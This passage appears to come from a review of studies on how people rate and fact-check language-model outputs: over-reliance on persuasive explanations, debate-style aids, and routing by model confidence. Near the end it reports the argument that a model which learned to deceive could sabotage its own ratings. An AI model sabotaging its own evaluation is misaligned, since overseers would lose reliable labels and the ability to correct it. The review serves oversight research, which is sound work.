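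People with passages scored 73% and people with explanations scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people with passages took 2.53 minutes per claim, and people with explanations took 1.01. At 14 dollars an hour, the minimum that Si and colleagues paid, a judgment cost about 59 cents with passages and 24 cents with an explanation.

### Claims on which the explanation was wrong

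The averages are similar, but the results differ greatly depending on whether GPT-3.5 was right about the claim. The table splits every group's results this way, including those of people who never saw the explanation.

| What the group saw | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
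| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| One explanation for each answer | 73% | 56% | about 69% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% |

The last two overall figures are estimates, calculated by weighting the split accuracies by 78% and 22%. The same calculation gives 76% for the explanation group, but the reported figure is 74%, so the estimates could be off by a couple of points.

When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanation scored 14 points below people who had no help, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the gap suggests, because each person saw only four or five wrong explanations and the gap is about 1.7 times its standard error. The 19-point gap between people who read explanations and people who read passages is somewhat firmer, at about 2.2 times its standard error.

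When participants wrote down how they had decided, those who had followed wrong explanations mostly said that the text looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so they do not seem to have noticed the errors.

When people in this group did resist a wrong explanation, the most common reason (40.7%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled it false, but gave a Massachusetts town as his place of death and a Bronx cemetery as his burial place in its explanation. One participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. Readers can catch this kind of error without outside knowledge,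 but they would not have this clue if a model gave consistent reasons for a wrong verdict.

People also rejected correct explanations. In 46.4% of those cases, they relied on their own knowledge or guessed. One participant accepted a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz because it matched a memory of touring the prison.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People with any aid had an average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when their judgment was wrong. Those who had passages, with or without an explanation, were more confident than those who had only explanations, both when they were right and when they were wrong.

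### Two explanations, or an explanation with the passages

Si and colleagues tried two ways of reducing over-reliance. In one, they prompted GPT-3.5 to explain why the claim was true and, separately, why it was false. They showed participants both explanations side by side, so participants no longer had a verdict to copy and had to work out which explanation was right. They compare this to a single-turn debate. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on the other claims.

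They did so mainly by comparing how convincing the two texts were (41.8%). That works badly when the model invents a fact for the wrong side. For example, one false claim said that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The text supporting the claim ranked him third and the text opposing it ranked him fifth, both supposedly based on Wikipedia, and participants had no passages to check. In another 26.9% of cases, the two texts gave the same answer because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the wrong side, and participants adopted that answer. A model that can argue well for either answer would remove that cue too.

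In the other arrangement, participants saw the passages and a single explanation that cited them. On claims that the explanation got wrong, they scored 43%, 11 points below people who had only the passages. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than the passages group, so they apparently did read the passages. Of those who judged correctly despite a wrong explanation, 63.5% said they had relied on the passages. People also made mistakes with the passages. When participants in this group went wrong despite a correct explanation, they had usually misread the evidence (38.1%) or found too little of it (28.6%). For the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times, the explanation listed nine tours and concluded that the evidence did not support the number. One participant, who had seen only a couple of tours in the passages, still marked the claim true.

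### How often the model has to be right

Where GPT-3.5 was right, people did 8 points better with its explanation than with the passages. Where it was wrong, they did 19 points worse. With p again the share of claims on which the model is right, overall accuracy is

with an explanation: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

with passages: 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

The explanation gives the better result when 0.08p is greater than 0.19(1 − p), where p is how often the model is right. This happens when p is above 0.19/0.27, or about 70%. GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, not far above that threshold, which explains why the two groups ended up so close.

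| Model right on | Raters with an explanation | Raters with passages | Raters with both | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 69% | 69% | 60% |
| 70% | 71% | 72% | 74% | 70% |
| 78% | 76% | 73% | 77% | 78% |
| 90% | 82% | 77% | 83% | 90% |
| 95% | 84% | 78% | 85% | 95% |

The last column weakens the case for explanations. Raters with an explanation outperform raters with passages once the model is right more than 70% of the time. Once it is right more than about 73% of the time, the model alone outperforms raters with an explanation, so a project that only wanted correct labels would do better to accept the model's verdicts. Explanations therefore beat both alternatives only between 70% and about 73%. Showing both passages and an explanation widens that range to between 58% and 77%.

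These thresholds are rough because each group had 16 people. If the true gain were one standard error larger than measured and the true loss one standard error smaller, the break-even point would be about 45%. If the gain were one standard error smaller and the loss one standard error larger, it would be about 90%.

Three raters reading explanations take about as much total time as one rater reading passages. If the three erred independently, a majority vote would raise their accuracy from 87% to 95% where the model was right and lower it from 35% to 28% where it was wrong. Given how often GPT-3.5 was right, overall accuracy would be about 81%, higher than that of one rater with passages. Most of the improvement comes from labels that agree more often with the model's verdicts, and a project could use those verdicts directly without paying raters.

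The calculation also assumes that 87%, 35%, 79% and 54% stay the same when the model improves, and there are several reasons to doubt that:

- A better model contradicts itself less. If every rater who was saved by a self-contradiction had been fooled instead, accuracy on wrong explanations would have been about 21%, and the break-even point would be about 80%.
- A better model's remaining errors probably concern harder claims. People with passages already did much worse on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, though they never saw its verdict. If their 54% fell to 45% and nothing else changed, the break-even point would drop to about 56%.
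- Raters who learn that a model is nearly always right may follow it more often, which would raise accuracy where it is right and lower it where it is wrong.

The share p also depends on which claims reach the raters. A model may be right on 95% of all claims but on far fewer of its low-confidence ones. If a project sends raters only the low-confidence claims, the lower figure is the one to compare with the threshold. Missing evidence also lowers p. GPT-3.5 was right on 80.4% of claims when the passages contained all the evidence needed, but on 67.6% when they did not.

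### Explanations and links when the verdict is always visible

In the Si experiment, the explanations contained GPT-3.5's verdict but the passages didn't, so comparing them can't show how much of the over-reliance came from the argument and how much from seeing an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by giving everyone the answer and varying what came with it.

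The researchers asked 308 American adults on Prolific eight yes-or-no or either-or questions each and showed them answers from an invented assistant called Theta. They used only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Theta was right on four of each participant's eight questions. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in mid-2024, wrote one explanation supporting the right answer and another supporting the wrong one. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and led to real, relevant pages.

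| | Answer alone | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy where Theta was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Average of the two | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Share who opened a link | – | – | 28% | 24% |

People accepted Theta's wrong answers 78.2% of the time when it gave no reasons, and an explanation raised that to 82.8%. Most of the deference in this experiment therefore didn't depend on Theta's arguments. The choice of questions contributed, because the researchers had picked ones on which people tend to guess wrong, and when answers came without explanations, participants accepted wrong ones more often than right ones.

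Links improved accuracy by 6 points where Theta was right and by 10 where it was wrong. Adding an explanation to the links raised accuracy by 6.5 points where Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 where it was wrong. By the break-even calculation, an explanation without links does better than links without an explanation when the model is right more than about 75% of the time, and links with an explanation do better than links without one when it is right more than 57% of the time. The corresponding thresholds in the Si experiment, which used passages, were 70% and 58%. The numbers are too noisy for so close a match to mean much, and Kim and colleagues showed a verdict alongside the links, but both experiments suggest that explanations help on average only when the model is right well over half the time.

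Participants opened links in only 25.8% of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. Where Theta was wrong, they scored 37.0% when they opened a link, 24.2% when they had links but didn't open them, and 19.5% when they had no links. Participants chose whether to click, so the more careful or doubtful ones may have clicked more. If everyone with links would have scored 19.5% without them, somewhat more than half of the improvement on wrong answers came from the quarter of cases where they clicked.

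Some participants treated the links themselves as a mark of quality. Several wrote that sources made an answer more credible, and 29 had rejected answers because the answers had no sources. This habit helped in the experiment, where every link was sound, but Kim and colleagues warn that poor or broken links could make a bad answer look trustworthy.

Here too, participants accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction. They still accepted them 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. The contradictions arose by chance in three particular questions,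 so part of the difference may come from the questions.

Participants' ratings of the explanations did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On a seven-point scale for how well the response justified its answer, explanations without links averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. A developer who used such ratings to choose between explanation styles would learn nothing about accuracy.

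### Evidence in the same window

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach. Their 208 participants, also from Prolific, saw claims from professional fact-checking sites. Each claim came with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, and a percentage for the model's certainty. Participants could open each of two evidence documents in the same window with one click. The researchers selected eight claims so that the verdict was right on four and wrong on four, with high and low certainty equally common in both sets.

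One group saw only a sentence restating the model's verdict and certainty. A second group saw an explanation that justified the verdict by quoting the documents. The third group saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which listed the passages that agreed or conflicted with the claim and described how each had affected the model's certainty. The researchers lightly edited the explanations to give them the same structure and similar length.

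The researchers first asked participants to mark each claim true or false. In three trial sessions, participants focused on the documents and largely ignored the model, because they could judge the claim without it. The researchers therefore asked them instead to imagine they had to publish an assessment of the claim, and to choose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research". Participants had five minutes per claim.

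| | Verdict and certainty only | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Said they had used the evidence | 67.8% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Said they had used the explanation | 34.4% | 61.4% | 59.5% |

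Participants cited the evidence more often than any other basis for their decisions, and only three of the 208 never opened a document. Participants given a written explanation opened fewer documents but did not follow the model significantly more often. Sun, one of the researchers, reprints the experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), with a separate test on the wrong predictions. That test also found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.31).

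They could have missed a small effect. People who saw an explanation of the verdict accepted wrong predictions 4 percentage points more often than people who didn't. Each group made only about 276 decisions about wrong predictions, so the margin of error on that difference is at least 8 points either way. The increase of about 5 points that Kim and colleagues found when they added an explanation to a bare wrong answer is within that margin.

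The outcome also measures how willing people were to rely on the model, rather than how often they would have labeled a claim correctly. Participants who chose to do more research may have thought the prediction was wrong or may just have been unsure, and they turned down about a quarter of the correct predictions as well. There was no group without a verdict, so the experiment can't show whether anyone did worse than an unaided person would have.

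The model's wrong verdicts were unusually easy to detect, because at least one of the documents Sun reprints contradicts each of the four. For the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, Qwen's verdict was "True", with 73% certainty, although one document contained the words "Yes, but not all tea bags". The explanation of the verdict left that sentence out and quoted others on how common plastic is, while the explanation of the uncertainty included it. Anyone who opened the document could find the mistake, whichever explanation they had. Participants noticed such mismatches, and some wrote that an explanation had helped them spot errors in the model's reasoning.

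The researchers deliberately left source names out of the documents, and several participants complained about this. Some judged credibility by the style of the text or whether it included statistics. Statistics do not show that a source is reliable, so raters who see excerpts without their sources may trust the wrong ones.

Warren and colleagues also relate reliance to trust. Across all participants, people who trusted the system more used its predictions more (a correlation of 0.43), but the reported correlation within each of the three groups is negative. These findings can't both be right, because average trust and average use barely differed between the groups.

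### Why the results differ

The harm from explanations varies across the three experiments, from 19 points relative to passages in the Si experiment to no detectable harm in the Warren experiment. Part of the difference comes from which groups were compared. Si and colleagues compared people who had an explanation but no passages with people who had passages but no verdict. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues and Warren and colleagues, everyone saw the verdict, and adding an explanation raised acceptance by a few points over the verdict alone. If the verdict alone causes most of the harm, removing the explanation but keeping the verdict will do little to prevent deference.

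Access to the evidence and its length also matter. Almost all of Warren's participants looked at the evidence, which was two short excerpts in the same window, while most of Kim's never left the page to look for it. In the Si experiment, even with the evidence on the page, people who had both passages and an explanation did worse when the explanation was wrong than people who had only passages. They had up to ten paragraphs to search through, and on some claims the decisive one was missing. Warren and colleagues caution that participants might catch fewer misleading explanations when the documents are longer or more complex.

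The response options probably contributed too. In the Si and Kim experiments, people had to choose one answer, so a participant with doubts but no better information had little reason not to follow the model. Warren's participants could ask for more research instead. Forms for rating language model responses often include a similar option, such as "Can't confidently assess" in the Google DeepMind task. Counting that option as an error encourages raters to guess or copy the model's verdict.

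The experiments agree that explanations make people check less. People given explanations opened fewer documents in the Warren experiment, finished in well under half the time in the Si experiment and clicked slightly less often in the Kim experiment, though the Kim difference could be due to chance. The experiments also agree that people catch wrong explanations mostly when the text contradicts itself or the evidence beside it. Sun notes that more powerful models may write more persuasive misleading explanations, so people in later experiments could catch fewer wrong explanations even if the models are right more often.

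None of the three experiments used the kinds of errors that raters of language models face. Si's claims were written to fool people, Kim's wrong answers were deliberately generated for the experiment, and Warren's four errors came from a model that misread documents it was given. A more realistic test would use sentences that a chatbot wrote for real users, provide a more accurate model as the aid, and vary the verdict, explanation and evidence separately, as Jain and colleagues did at Google DeepMind.

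## Ten versions of one fact-checking assistant

Jain and colleagues used the sentence-rating task described at the beginning. They trained one fact-checking assistant, showed different parts of its output to separate groups of raters, and compared each group with raters who had no assistant. They also tried accepting the assistant's verdict for most sentences and asking people only about the rest. The paper came out in October 2025, but the sentences date from late 2023 and early 2024, and the assistant is a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model.

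Bridgers (2024) described the set-up as a kind of sandwich in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk she gave before the team had results to share. The assistant is better at checking facts than the raters but worse than the trained fact-checkers. Because the fact-checkers supply the gold labels, the researchers can measure how close the raters and the assistant together come to expert quality. They could not do this if the assistant already outperformed everyone available to check it.

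### How the assistant works

The assistant checks one sentence at a time, in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim. Each query returns about five results with short snippets, and the assistant keeps searching until it has enough to judge.
3. It selects the most relevant quotes from the snippets and lists them with their web addresses.
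4. It writes a short explanation for each claim, citing the quotes, and labels the claim.
5. It combines these labels into one for the whole sentence, by the same rule that the raters follow.

Jain and colleagues took inspiration from automated checkers such as SAFE, but trained their model on examples written by skilled raters who followed the same five steps with the same search tool. A program checked each example before the writer could submit it. Every explanation had to cite a quote, every listed quote had to appear in an explanation, and every quote had to match a search snippet word for word. The program later applied the same checks to the assistant's output, so the assistant can't show a rater an invented quote, although a genuine quote can still come from a bad page or lack context.

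For every sentence, the researchers ran the assistant 50 times. About 33 of the 50 outputs passed the program's checks on average, and the most common label among them became the verdict. The confidence score measures how lopsided this vote was:

confidence = (valid outputs with the majority label) / (all valid outputs)

Each verdict was either "Accurate" or "Inaccurate", so confidence ran from 0.5 to 1. If 20 of 33 outputs labeled a sentence accurate, the verdict was "Accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. Jain and colleagues found the scores fairly well calibrated, meaning that verdicts with a confidence of about 0.9, for example, were right about 90% of the time.

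Raters saw only one of the outputs. A separate model, trained on people's preferences between pairs of fact-checks, scored each output, and the researchers displayed the highest-scoring one that agreed with the majority verdict. Raters who saw the full fact-check therefore read one argument for that verdict, even when 13 of the 33 outputs had reached the opposite conclusion.

The test set contained 1,918 sentences. The researchers dropped any sentence that one of the three trained fact-checkers thought had nothing to check, so the set leaves out some borderline cases that ordinary rating work would include.

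### Routing by confidence

In a December 2024 post, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues distinguished two ways of combining people and models. In rater assistance, people judge with the model's help. In hybridization, people and the model judge separately and a rule decides whose judgment to use for each item. Jain and colleagues tested routing by confidence, which accepts the assistant's verdict on a sentence if the assistant is more confident than a set threshold and otherwise uses the majority vote of about five unaided raters.

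At a threshold of 0.62, people decided 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the reported ones.

| | 1,638 confident sentences | 280 doubtful sentences | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | about 92% | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Majority vote of unaided raters | about 82% | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| Routed | about 92% | 71.3% | 89.3% |

The gain depends on how many sentences go to people and how much better than the assistant they are on those sentences:

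A_routed = A_model + s · (H_s − M_s)

Here s is the share of sentences that people decide, and H_s and M_s are the accuracy of the people and of the model on that share. With the figures above, 87.7 + 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) gives 89.3. The people were less accurate on the doubtful sentences than on the others, but the assistant's accuracy fell much more. Routing produced a net gain of about 30 correctly judged sentences over the assistant alone, a statistically significant improvement (p = .012).

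Routing also saved most of the labor, since people had to judge only 15% of the sentences. But of the roughly 236 sentences the assistant got wrong, only 111 were in the doubtful group that went to people. The assistant was more confident about the other 125, so they would have kept their wrong labels even if the raters had been perfect. Routed accuracy could therefore not have exceeded about 93.5%.

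The researchers picked the threshold because it gave nearly the best result on the same 1,918 sentences, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A threshold chosen this way may do worse on other sentences. The risk seems modest within this dataset, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the assistant alone, and the same threshold also gave a gain on new ratings collected later. But those ratings covered the same sentences and used the same verdicts, so they don't show that 0.62 would work on other material.

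### What each group of raters saw

Jain and colleagues then tested whether an aid made people more accurate on the doubtful sentences than they were alone. They ran ten conditions, each with a separate group from the same pool of Prolific workers, and recruited for 256 hours of rating in each. They spread previous participants evenly across the groups. The raters judged all 611 sentences with a confidence of 0.75 or lower, in case better ratings justified a higher threshold for sending sentences to people. The main results cover the 280 that the first experiment had sent to people.

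One group had no aid. The other nine saw the following:

- search queries and results only
- search results and the selected quotes
- the overall verdict only
- the overall verdict and the confidence score
- quotes and reasoning, with or without verdicts and with or without confidence (four conditions)
- two complete fact-checks, one concluding "Accurate" and the other "Inaccurate", which the researchers called a debate

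The aid appeared in a blue box with a warning that it could be misleading and that even word-for-word quotes could be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. A tutorial had already told raters that the assistant made mistakes and that they should use its information only as far as they found it valid. Raters in all ten groups could also search the web themselves. Any raters who deferred to the assistant therefore did so despite being warned and being able to check its claims.

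Only search results with quotes produced significantly better ratings than no aid, at 73.3% against 67.3% (p = .023). Search results alone gave 68.7%. The six conditions with verdicts, confidence or reasoning all scored slightly above the unaided group, but not significantly. The debate group scored lowest, at 64.9%, though its difference from the unaided group was also not significant.

### When the verdict was right and when it was wrong

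The assistant's verdict was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences. The table shows how raters did on those sentences and on the rest. Figures marked "about" are estimates from the reported averages and regression coefficients. For search results alone, the paper's coefficient is inconsistent with its test statistic. The estimate uses the test statistic because it fits the overall average.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
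|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | about 72% | about 64% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 68% | about 78% | about 53% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | about 69% | 84% | about 46% |
| Debate | 64.9% | about 69% | about 59% |

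Quotes helped by 8 points where the assistant was right (p = .009) and did not hurt where it was wrong. The conditions with both reasoning and verdicts helped the most where the assistant was right, by 13 to 15 points, but hurt by about 16 points where it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the averages for those groups look unremarkable.

The three conditions missing from the table (a verdict alone, and reasoning without verdicts, with or without confidence) fell between these results. Raters in those groups scored at least about 78% where the assistant was right and roughly 53% to 57% where it was wrong. Accuracy on wrong verdicts dropped in all three groups, though the drops were not statistically significant. Removing the verdict can't completely hide the conclusion, since the reasoning explains why each claim is or isn't accurate.

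Here a verdict with reasons did more harm than a verdict alone, whereas in the Kim experiment the bare answer did most of the harm. The loss was at most about 8 points without reasons and roughly double that with them. Raters who can search may be better able to resist a label than a paragraph that cites real web pages.

Showing raters the assistant's confidence score did little to protect them from its mistakes. The score was 62% or lower on all 280 sentences, so raters who saw it learned that the assistant was little better than chance. Yet they were only about 46% accurate where the assistant was wrong, almost the same as raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts without the score.

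By the break-even calculation used for the earlier experiments, showing raters quotes, reasoning and verdicts together gives better labels than quotes alone when the assistant is right more than about 74% of the time. The assistant was right far less often than that on the doubtful sentences, but its accuracy across all 1,918 sentences was well above 74%, so the more persuasive aids would probably have produced better labels on average over the full set. Accepting the assistant's verdicts without raters would have been better still, since Jain and colleagues report that no group of aided raters matched the assistant over the whole set.

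The assistant may find the right page and quote the right sentence but misinterpret it. A rater who sees only the quote can still draw the correct conclusion, which may be why raters with quotes did slightly better than unaided raters even where the assistant's verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their split groups these cases with those where the quotes were misleading. Separating them would require gold labels for the evidence and each reasoning step, as well as for the sentence. The split also doesn't show whether quotes helped raters catch more errors or stopped them from flagging accurate sentences.

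Debate caused no measurable over-reliance, but it did not help raters when the assistant was right, and their overall accuracy was significantly lower than in the quotes condition (p = .003). Jain and colleagues mention two weaknesses in their version of debate, which are that they had not trained the model to argue for both sides and that raters had twice as much text as in the next longest condition.

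They also suggest that raters may have ignored the debate and the bare search results. The timing data fit this poorly for search results, because every aid made raters slower than working alone, and search results without quotes slowed them most. Raters seem to have read the results but learned little that they would not have found themselves. The assistant selected its quotes by sorting through those results, so the quotes may help partly because raters didn't have to do that reading themselves.

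### How far the result for quotes can be trusted

Jain and colleagues compared nine aids with the same unaided group, and the p-value of .023 for quotes does not account for the other eight comparisons. If none of the aids had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be 1 − (1 − .023)^9, or about 19%. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, gives .21. That correction is somewhat too strict when all the comparisons share one baseline, but Dunnett's test, which is designed for this case, would require a z-score of about 2.7, and the observed z-score was 2.27. The advantage of quotes is therefore not statistically significant after correction. Neither is the stronger result on sentences where the assistant was right, whose p-value rises from .009 to .08.

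The size of the gain from quotes is also slightly uncertain. The caption of the chart that compares the conditions gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, while the text and the appendix give 67.3%. Unaided accuracy was 71.3% on three fifths of the sentences and 61.5% on the rest, which averages to 67.4% and supports the lower number. If the caption were right, the gain would be four points instead of six.

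After correction for multiple tests, this comparison alone can't show whether the six-point gain was real or due to chance, though quotes may still help. A repeat with new raters and a new unaided group would be more informative. The paper includes two partial repeats, and both found a smaller gain.

### Paying for accuracy

Raters might defer because checking is tedious and nobody pays them extra for it. To test this, Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus equal to the hourly rate. A rater earned it by completing at least six ratings and getting at least 80% of them right.

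| | All 280 sentences, no bonus | All 280 sentences, bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 67.1% |

None of the three changes was significant. With a bonus, the advantage of quotes over no aid shrank from 6 points to 3.5 and was no longer significant (p = .35). The aided groups worked a week after the unaided one, so even this comparison is not perfectly matched.

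The bonus appeared to make unaided raters more careful on hard sentences. Their accuracy on sentences the assistant got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = .049). Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts did not improve. Their accuracy on the same sentences, estimated from the regression, was about 40%, which is 27 points below that of unaided raters with a bonus. The gap should have narrowed if lack of effort were the main cause of deference to the assistant.

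The design of the bonus may have weakened it. A rater who is right 68% of the time has about a 14% chance of reaching 80% accuracy over 25 sentences, but a 38% chance over six. Rating fewer sentences therefore improved an average rater's chance of earning the bonus, and one who worked through a normal session could expect to miss it. Raters offered a bonus did, however, take longer over each sentence. Paying for each correct label would be a cleaner test of incentives.

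### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues later ran four conditions on all 1,918 sentences: no aid, search results with quotes, quotes with reasoning and verdicts, and quotes with reasoning, verdicts and confidence. Anyone in the pool could take part, and in more than one condition.

Unaided raters had become much more accurate. Their individual accuracy was 82.7% on the whole set, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and 74.1% on the 280 doubtful sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave. The majority vote reached 85.8%, but its improvement is less clear because the paper gives two figures for the first wave, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in the appendix. The two figures differ perhaps because of different rules for ties. If the higher one is correct, practice made individual raters more accurate but barely changed their majority vote.

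On the doubtful sentences, quotes no longer gave practised raters a detectable advantage. Judging by the routed accuracy, they scored about 75% individually with quotes and 74% without. Showing reasoning with verdicts made no significant difference, but also showing the confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%, significantly below that of unaided raters (p = .004). This most complete version of the aid had been roughly neutral for less experienced raters.

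One explanation is that quotes spare beginners searches they would do badly, and raters get better at searching with practice. A rater who has checked hundreds of sentences already knows to look for the original source or a second page, so the assistant's quotes add little. Jain and colleagues point out that the raters had also worked on fact-checking tasks for other teams. But people who return to a tedious job several times may have been good at it from the start, and comparing averages between waves can't separate learning from this selection. Some of the unaided raters had also used the aids in earlier waves or in other conditions of this wave, and may have learned to look for a decisive quote.

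Either way, a trial on newly recruited raters can overstate how much an aid will help an experienced team, and a team that adopts the aid should periodically repeat the comparison with an unaided group.

### Where the 91.3% comes from

The paper's best result came from combining the two methods. The assistant's verdict was kept for the 1,638 sentences where it was confident, and people with search results and quotes decided the other 280. This gave 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unaided people decided those 280 and 87.7% for the assistant alone. Jain and colleagues report that the two-point gain from quotes was significant (p = .001).

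However, the 91.3% and the 89.3% come from different waves. The second wave had produced too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so the researchers collected a new set of ratings with quotes and let all previous participants join. They ran no unaided group alongside it and instead compared the result with the unaided majority votes from the first wave, whose raters had less practice. The 611 doubtful sentences also had somewhat more votes in the new set, an average of 6.4 compared with 5.3 in the first wave.

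The last wave had both groups at the same time. All of these figures use a threshold of 0.62 and majority votes:

| Who decided the 280 sentences | Wave | Average votes per sentence | Routed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided raters | First | 5.3 | 89.3% |
| Raters with quotes | Separate follow-up | 6.4 | 91.3% |
| Unaided raters | Last | 3.6 | 90.3% |
| Raters with quotes | Last | 3.6 | 90.5% |
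| Raters with quotes, reasoning and verdicts | Last | 3.6 | 89.3% |
| Raters with quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Last | 3.6 | 88.9% |

When aided and unaided raters worked at the same time, quotes added 0.2 points, or about four sentences out of 1,918, compared with about 38 sentences for the two-point gain. Practice and the larger number of votes could account for much of the difference, although the raters in the last wave may also have been past the stage at which quotes help. Nobody measured how well unaided raters would have done in the follow-up, so the quotes' contribution to the 91.3% is unknown. Individual raters with quotes scored 75.1% on the doubtful sentences in the follow-up, 8 points above the unaided raters of the second wave and 1 point above those of the last.

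The evidence that routing beats the assistant alone is much stronger than the evidence that quotes make routing better. Every group in the table outperformed the assistant alone, even those whose aids lowered their accuracy, because people were still better than the assistant on the sentences where its confidence was low. Raising the threshold to 0.7 brought the last wave's best results to 90.4% without an aid and 90.7% with quotes.

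### Routing on other tasks and with newer models

For routing to help, people had to outperform the model where it was unsure, and the confidence score had to be able to identify those cases. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested both conditions with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Jain led this project too. The questions covered factual knowledge, reading long texts, difficult science and detecting deception. The researchers chose their thresholds on 40% of the questions and measured accuracy on the other 60%, which removes the doubt about whether the thresholds were tuned to the test questions.

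Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. It could add little because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The confidence scores were also similar for right and wrong answers, so the rule often sent the wrong questions to people. Even on the questions where the model was least confident, it outscored unaided people, 37.7% to 28.4%. In the Google DeepMind data, by contrast, people had been 11 points ahead of the assistant on the doubtful sentences.

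The newer GPT-5-mini outscored people on both factual datasets in this collection. On questions that need a web search, it scored 86.7%, against 69.4% for a majority of people. On short factual questions it scored 98.3%, against 81.7%, and Xu and colleagues left that dataset out of the routing experiment because there was almost nothing left to correct. Answering a question is a different task from checking a sentence in someone else's answer, so these figures don't transfer directly to rating work, but they suggest that a threshold chosen for a 2024 assistant would need revisiting for a newer one.

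Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep human raters even if models overtake people on doubtful items. They argue that people may still notice particular weaknesses that models share, that a model which learned to deceive could sabotage its own ratings, and that people are correct by definition about what people want. A reader of the December 2024 post disputed the third reason, because people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers on reflection. This dispute matters little for factual accuracy, since a date doesn't become correct because raters accept it. The case for keeping people to check facts depends on whether they catch errors that models miss.

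In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues measured this in October 2026 on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Jain is again a senior author, now at Sampura Research, a nonprofit that members of the team left Google DeepMind to start. The researchers define the opportunity, Ω, as the share of items that people get right and the model gets wrong, and the risk, R, as the share that the model gets right and people get wrong. A perfect router, which always picked the correct answer when either side had one, would beat the more accurate side by the smaller of Ω and R.

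With Anthropic's Sonnet as the model, R was 15.5% and Ω was 12.7%, so a perfect router would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. People also complemented a model better than another model did. The correlation between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. These numbers partly reflect the choice of material, because the researchers kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%.

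In practice, routing achieved almost none of the possible gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. Even with the routing rule that did best on the test items for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better single source. The models' stated confidence was somewhat informative, but not enough to reliably identify the items on which people should overrule the model. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, compared with 50% by chance.

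Raters were less useful for this purpose when they had aids. In one condition, they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale and no confidence score. Where Sonnet's own answer was wrong, three-person committees were 36.7% accurate without the aid and 20.6% accurate with it. Where Sonnet was right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the aid. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the aid caused the difference. The largest loss was on 300 factual questions, where committees with the candidate answers scored 26.3 points lower than those without. Sonnet had no access to a search engine when it wrote the candidates.

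## Model-written critiques

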